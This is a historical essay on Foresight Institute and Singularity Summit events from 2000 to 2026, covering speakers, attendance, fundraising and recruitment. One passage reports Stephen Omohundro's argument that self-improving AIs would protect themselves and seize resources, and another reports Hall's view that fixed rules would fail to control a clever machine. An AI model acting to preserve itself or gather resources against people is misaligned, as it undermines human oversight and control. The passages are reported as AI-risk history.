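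The announced questions also continued old discussions. Bostrom was to consider whether superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology weapons, as he had argued in his 2002 article. Drexler's question was whether molecular machines would help build more complex ones and so speed up change. Yudkowsky asked how people could shape an "intelligence explosion", in which smarter machines design still smarter ones, so that it would benefit humanity.

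The blog post *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* (2006) compares the Summit with an AGI workshop held near Washington a week later. It criticizes people at such events, particularly those interested in the Singularity, for working alone and having no common vocabulary. It also criticizes theorists for a bias against action.

### Foresight's ideas before a larger audience

The second Summit was held over two days in San Francisco in September 2007. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reported about 600 people there. At least nine of the 20 or so speakers had been on Foresight programmes, and two of them spoke on subjects they had covered at the May 2000 gathering.

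J. Storrs Hall still thought fixed rules would fail to control a clever machine. To show why, he imagined applying the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian legal code, to the accounting fraud at Enron. He wanted AI to have a conscience, which could extend moral rules to situations their writers never foresaw. He also recommended making an AI's source code public. Robin Hanson had pointed out to him that corporations are already superhuman psychopaths, and Hall reasoned that outside audits help control them.

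Peter Voss was more optimistic than he had been in his notes on runaway AI. He talked about cheaper goods, an end to poverty and AI assistants that would help people make better moral choices. He had also shortened his forecast and now thought human-level AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five, which proved too early.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an argument that became important in later work on AI risk. He expected self-improving AIs to behave like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory. Such an agent can usually get more of whatever it wants by using resources efficiently, protecting itself, acquiring more resources and finding new ways to reach its goals. An AI could therefore compete dangerously with people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. Omohundro proposed teaching AIs human values such as compassion.

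Omohundro presented his argument at the Singularity Summit, and two months later he led a session on self-improving AI at Foresight's Vision Weekend. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had once timed his papers for Foresight's gatherings.

### The Summit's later years and its sale

The series continued every year, in San Jose, New York and San Francisco. According to Forbes (2009), the October 2009 event drew more than 800 people, who paid $498 each. Two hedge fund managers flew from London because they considered the Singularity vital to their long-term investments.

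The overlap with Foresight shrank as the Summit attracted better-known scientists and writers. The 20 speakers in October 2012 included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker. Only Hanson, Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge are known to have been on the programmes of Foresight meetings.

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a school for entrepreneurs interested in fast-changing technologies, announced that it had bought the Summit from the Singularity Institute. Shortly afterwards, the institute took its present name and shifted its effort from public outreach to mathematical research on Friendly AI. The *Timeline* notes that Joshua Fox, who thought the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute, approved.

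Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its original form. Effective altruists later started EA Global, a conference series that inherited some of the Summit's character. Amy Willey Labenz, the Summit's executive producer from 2010 to 2012, organized EA Global in some years. EA Global is therefore a clearer organizational successor to the Summit than Foresight's weekends are.

### Where recruits and donors came from

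The best evidence about recruitment points to LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky started in February 2009 with posts he had written for Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. In its 2009 review, the Singularity Institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". Many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had discovered the institute there. The institute also ran the Summit, so it had little reason to exaggerate the website's importance at the conference's expense.

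In February 2010, Yudkowsky published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction in which Harry is a gifted young scientist. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, several of the institute's larger donors first encountered the institute through this story.

No comparable record connects a named recruit or donor to the Summit. Thiel's matching drive ended three months before the first Summit, and Edwin Evans was already donating in 2004. Jaan Tallinn spoke at the 2011 and 2012 Summits, but he had already offered to match donations in December 2010. The Summit drew hundreds of paying guests, so it probably won some supporters and may have strengthened the commitment of existing ones.

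The history of LessWrong also lends some support to the account that traces the institute's origins to email. Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about the Singularity on a mailing list in 1998, and the website grew out of a blog they shared. The institute was still finding supporters ten years later through writing that anyone could read for free.

### Convergence08

By 2008, the two organizations were supporting each other's events. Foresight was a partner of that October's Summit in San Jose. Three weeks later, on 15 and 16 November, both were among the six supporting organizations of Convergence08, an unconference at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View. Foresight Institute's *Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Revolutions to be Explored at Convergence08 Unconference* (2008) gives the subject as how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science affect one another.

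The organizers announced debates on synthetic biology, longevity and AI. The debaters included Goertzel, Omohundro and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. *Convergence08*, a participant's blog post (Peter, 2008), describes about 300 people whose average quality was unusually high, though no one stood out. The participant tried so many sessions that he absorbed none in depth and came home with a long list of small ideas.

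The Lifeboat Foundation (2008), a group concerned with threats to human survival, advertised a one-day conference on global catastrophic risks, with Yudkowsky taking part. It was scheduled for 14 November at the same museum, before the main event. Bostrom had presented this subject in a Foresight side meeting seven years earlier.

### Hall's presidency and the 2010 conference

On 11 February 2009 Foresight appointed Hall president. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009) drops "Nanotech" from the institute's name and includes AI and biotechnology in its mission. Peterson, who became vice president, said Hall's expertise would allow Foresight to cover more technologies, which Brian Atkins had hoped for in 2000.

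Foresight Institute held a conference on molecular manufacturing and AGI on 16 and 17 January 2010. Its *Foresight 2010* explains why the two topics belong together. Foresight's 1989 vision of nanotechnology had two essential parts, working with atomic precision and building "autogenous" systems, which can produce more of themselves. Researchers had since taken up atomic precision, but most had neglected autogenous systems. Foresight counted both nanofactories and self-improving AIs as autogenous.

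Its concern was the speed of growth. Since the Industrial Revolution, economies had grown by up to 7% a year, while computing power had grown by up to 70%. Over ten years, the first rate gives

1.07^10 ≈ 2,

and the second gives

1.70^10 ≈ 200.

Something growing at the first rate would double in a decade, while at the second it would grow to 200 times its size. Foresight argued that the effect on society would be profound if factories and intellectual work began to improve the way computers do. In the 1998 debate, Hanson had similarly considered what would happen if the economy grew as fast as computing power.

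The analogy between nanofactories and AI has limits. A nanofactory that builds a copy of itself adds capacity but, unlike a self-improving AI, doesn't get better at building the next one.

The Foresight Institute lists the Singularity Institute's "Don't Fear the Singularity, but Be Careful: Friendly AI Design" among the conference's talks, alongside others from Stanford and Cornell. The Singularity Institute had met Foresight's members in April 2001, during their dinner break. The conference's two-day rate in 2010 was $175, about a third of the price of the Singularity Summit three months earlier.

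### Thiel's fundraising evening and the Google meeting

Peterson was president again by December 2010, when the Thiel Foundation invited eight organizations to present to wealthy guests at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts. The eight included Foresight, the Singularity Institute and Singularity University, and each had about five minutes. Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* reproduces press reports of the evening. The foundation would match gifts made before New Year's Day, dollar for dollar, up to $1,000 per guest for each organization.

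The journalist Wade Roush estimated that 200 people were there. On that estimate, the most that any one organization could receive in matching money was

200 × $1,000 = $200,000,

and all eight together could receive $1.6 million. These are upper limits, and the actual gifts may have been much smaller.

Thiel and Yudkowsky had spoken at Foresight's gathering ten years earlier. Now Foresight and the Singularity Institute were both asking Thiel's friends for money. Thiel had also donated to Foresight, so he evidently supported several futurist causes, and his gifts to the Singularity Institute don't show that he considered AI the only important one.

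Foresight held its 25th anniversary conference at Google's headquarters in Mountain View on 25 and 26 June 2011. *Last day to register for Foresight Google Mountain View* (2011), a LessWrong post, recommended the conference to readers in the area. The speakers named in the post were mostly nanotechnologists and entrepreneurs, including Jim Von Ehr and Luke Nosek. Foresight also planned a reunion banquet for its Senior Associates, according to its *Foresight 25th anniversary* (2011).

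The Foresight Institute (2011) reported that on Sunday afternoon there was standing room only in a venue for 236 people. Attendees included students from Singularity University and Thiel Fellows, young people whom Thiel's foundation paid to pursue projects outside university. Voss praised almost all the talks. The volunteers included Anissimov, by then the Singularity Institute's media director, and Chris Hibbert, who had helped with Foresight's prediction market. The personal ties had lasted, but Foresight said it was leaning toward a more technical meeting next.

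### The weekends of 2025 and 2026

Foresight later revived the Vision Weekend as a yearly event and looked for guests among effective altruists. *2023 Vision Weekend San Francisco* (2023), an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes weekends in two countries. It names past collaborators familiar to effective altruists, including Tallinn, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord.

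Most of the subjects from 2000 are still among the Foresight Institute's themes for 2026, which include "Secure & Sovereign AI", molecular manufacturing, and longevity research and cryonics. The listed speakers include Peterson, Merkle, and Mark Miller, who influenced Hanson's work on idea futures in the 1980s. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also listed. The fellows and grantees include people from the AI safety organizations FAR AI and SaferAI.

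The audience has changed more than the subjects. In 2000 the Foresight Institute invited 200 "of the most forward-looking people around", and the core of the group was donors who had pledged money for five years. About 300 academics, company founders, funders and activists now attend the weekends, and they can buy a ticket for a single event. The people leading sessions on AI in 2000 were predicting a technology that did not exist, while many of today's speakers work for organizations that build AI, study its risks or fund research.

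Foresight also now puts more emphasis on practical results. Guests in May 2000 were supposed to picture a future they wanted and spread ideas that might bring it about. Foresight suggested in 2001 that making contacts was perhaps the most valuable part of its gatherings, but most of the 2001 programme was about how nanotechnology would change society. Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2025* (2025) shows that the whole second day was about funding, with sessions on venture capital, philanthropy, government money and cryptocurrency. Foresight offered $10,000 for the best project pitch that year.

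The first day's theme was "AI for X", or how AI could advance other technologies, from cryonics to fusion power. AI security shared a session with cryptography, and Sandberg gave a talk called "AI & Leviathan". Most of the day was about AI as an automated engineer for other technologies, much as *Engines of Creation* had described it in 1986.
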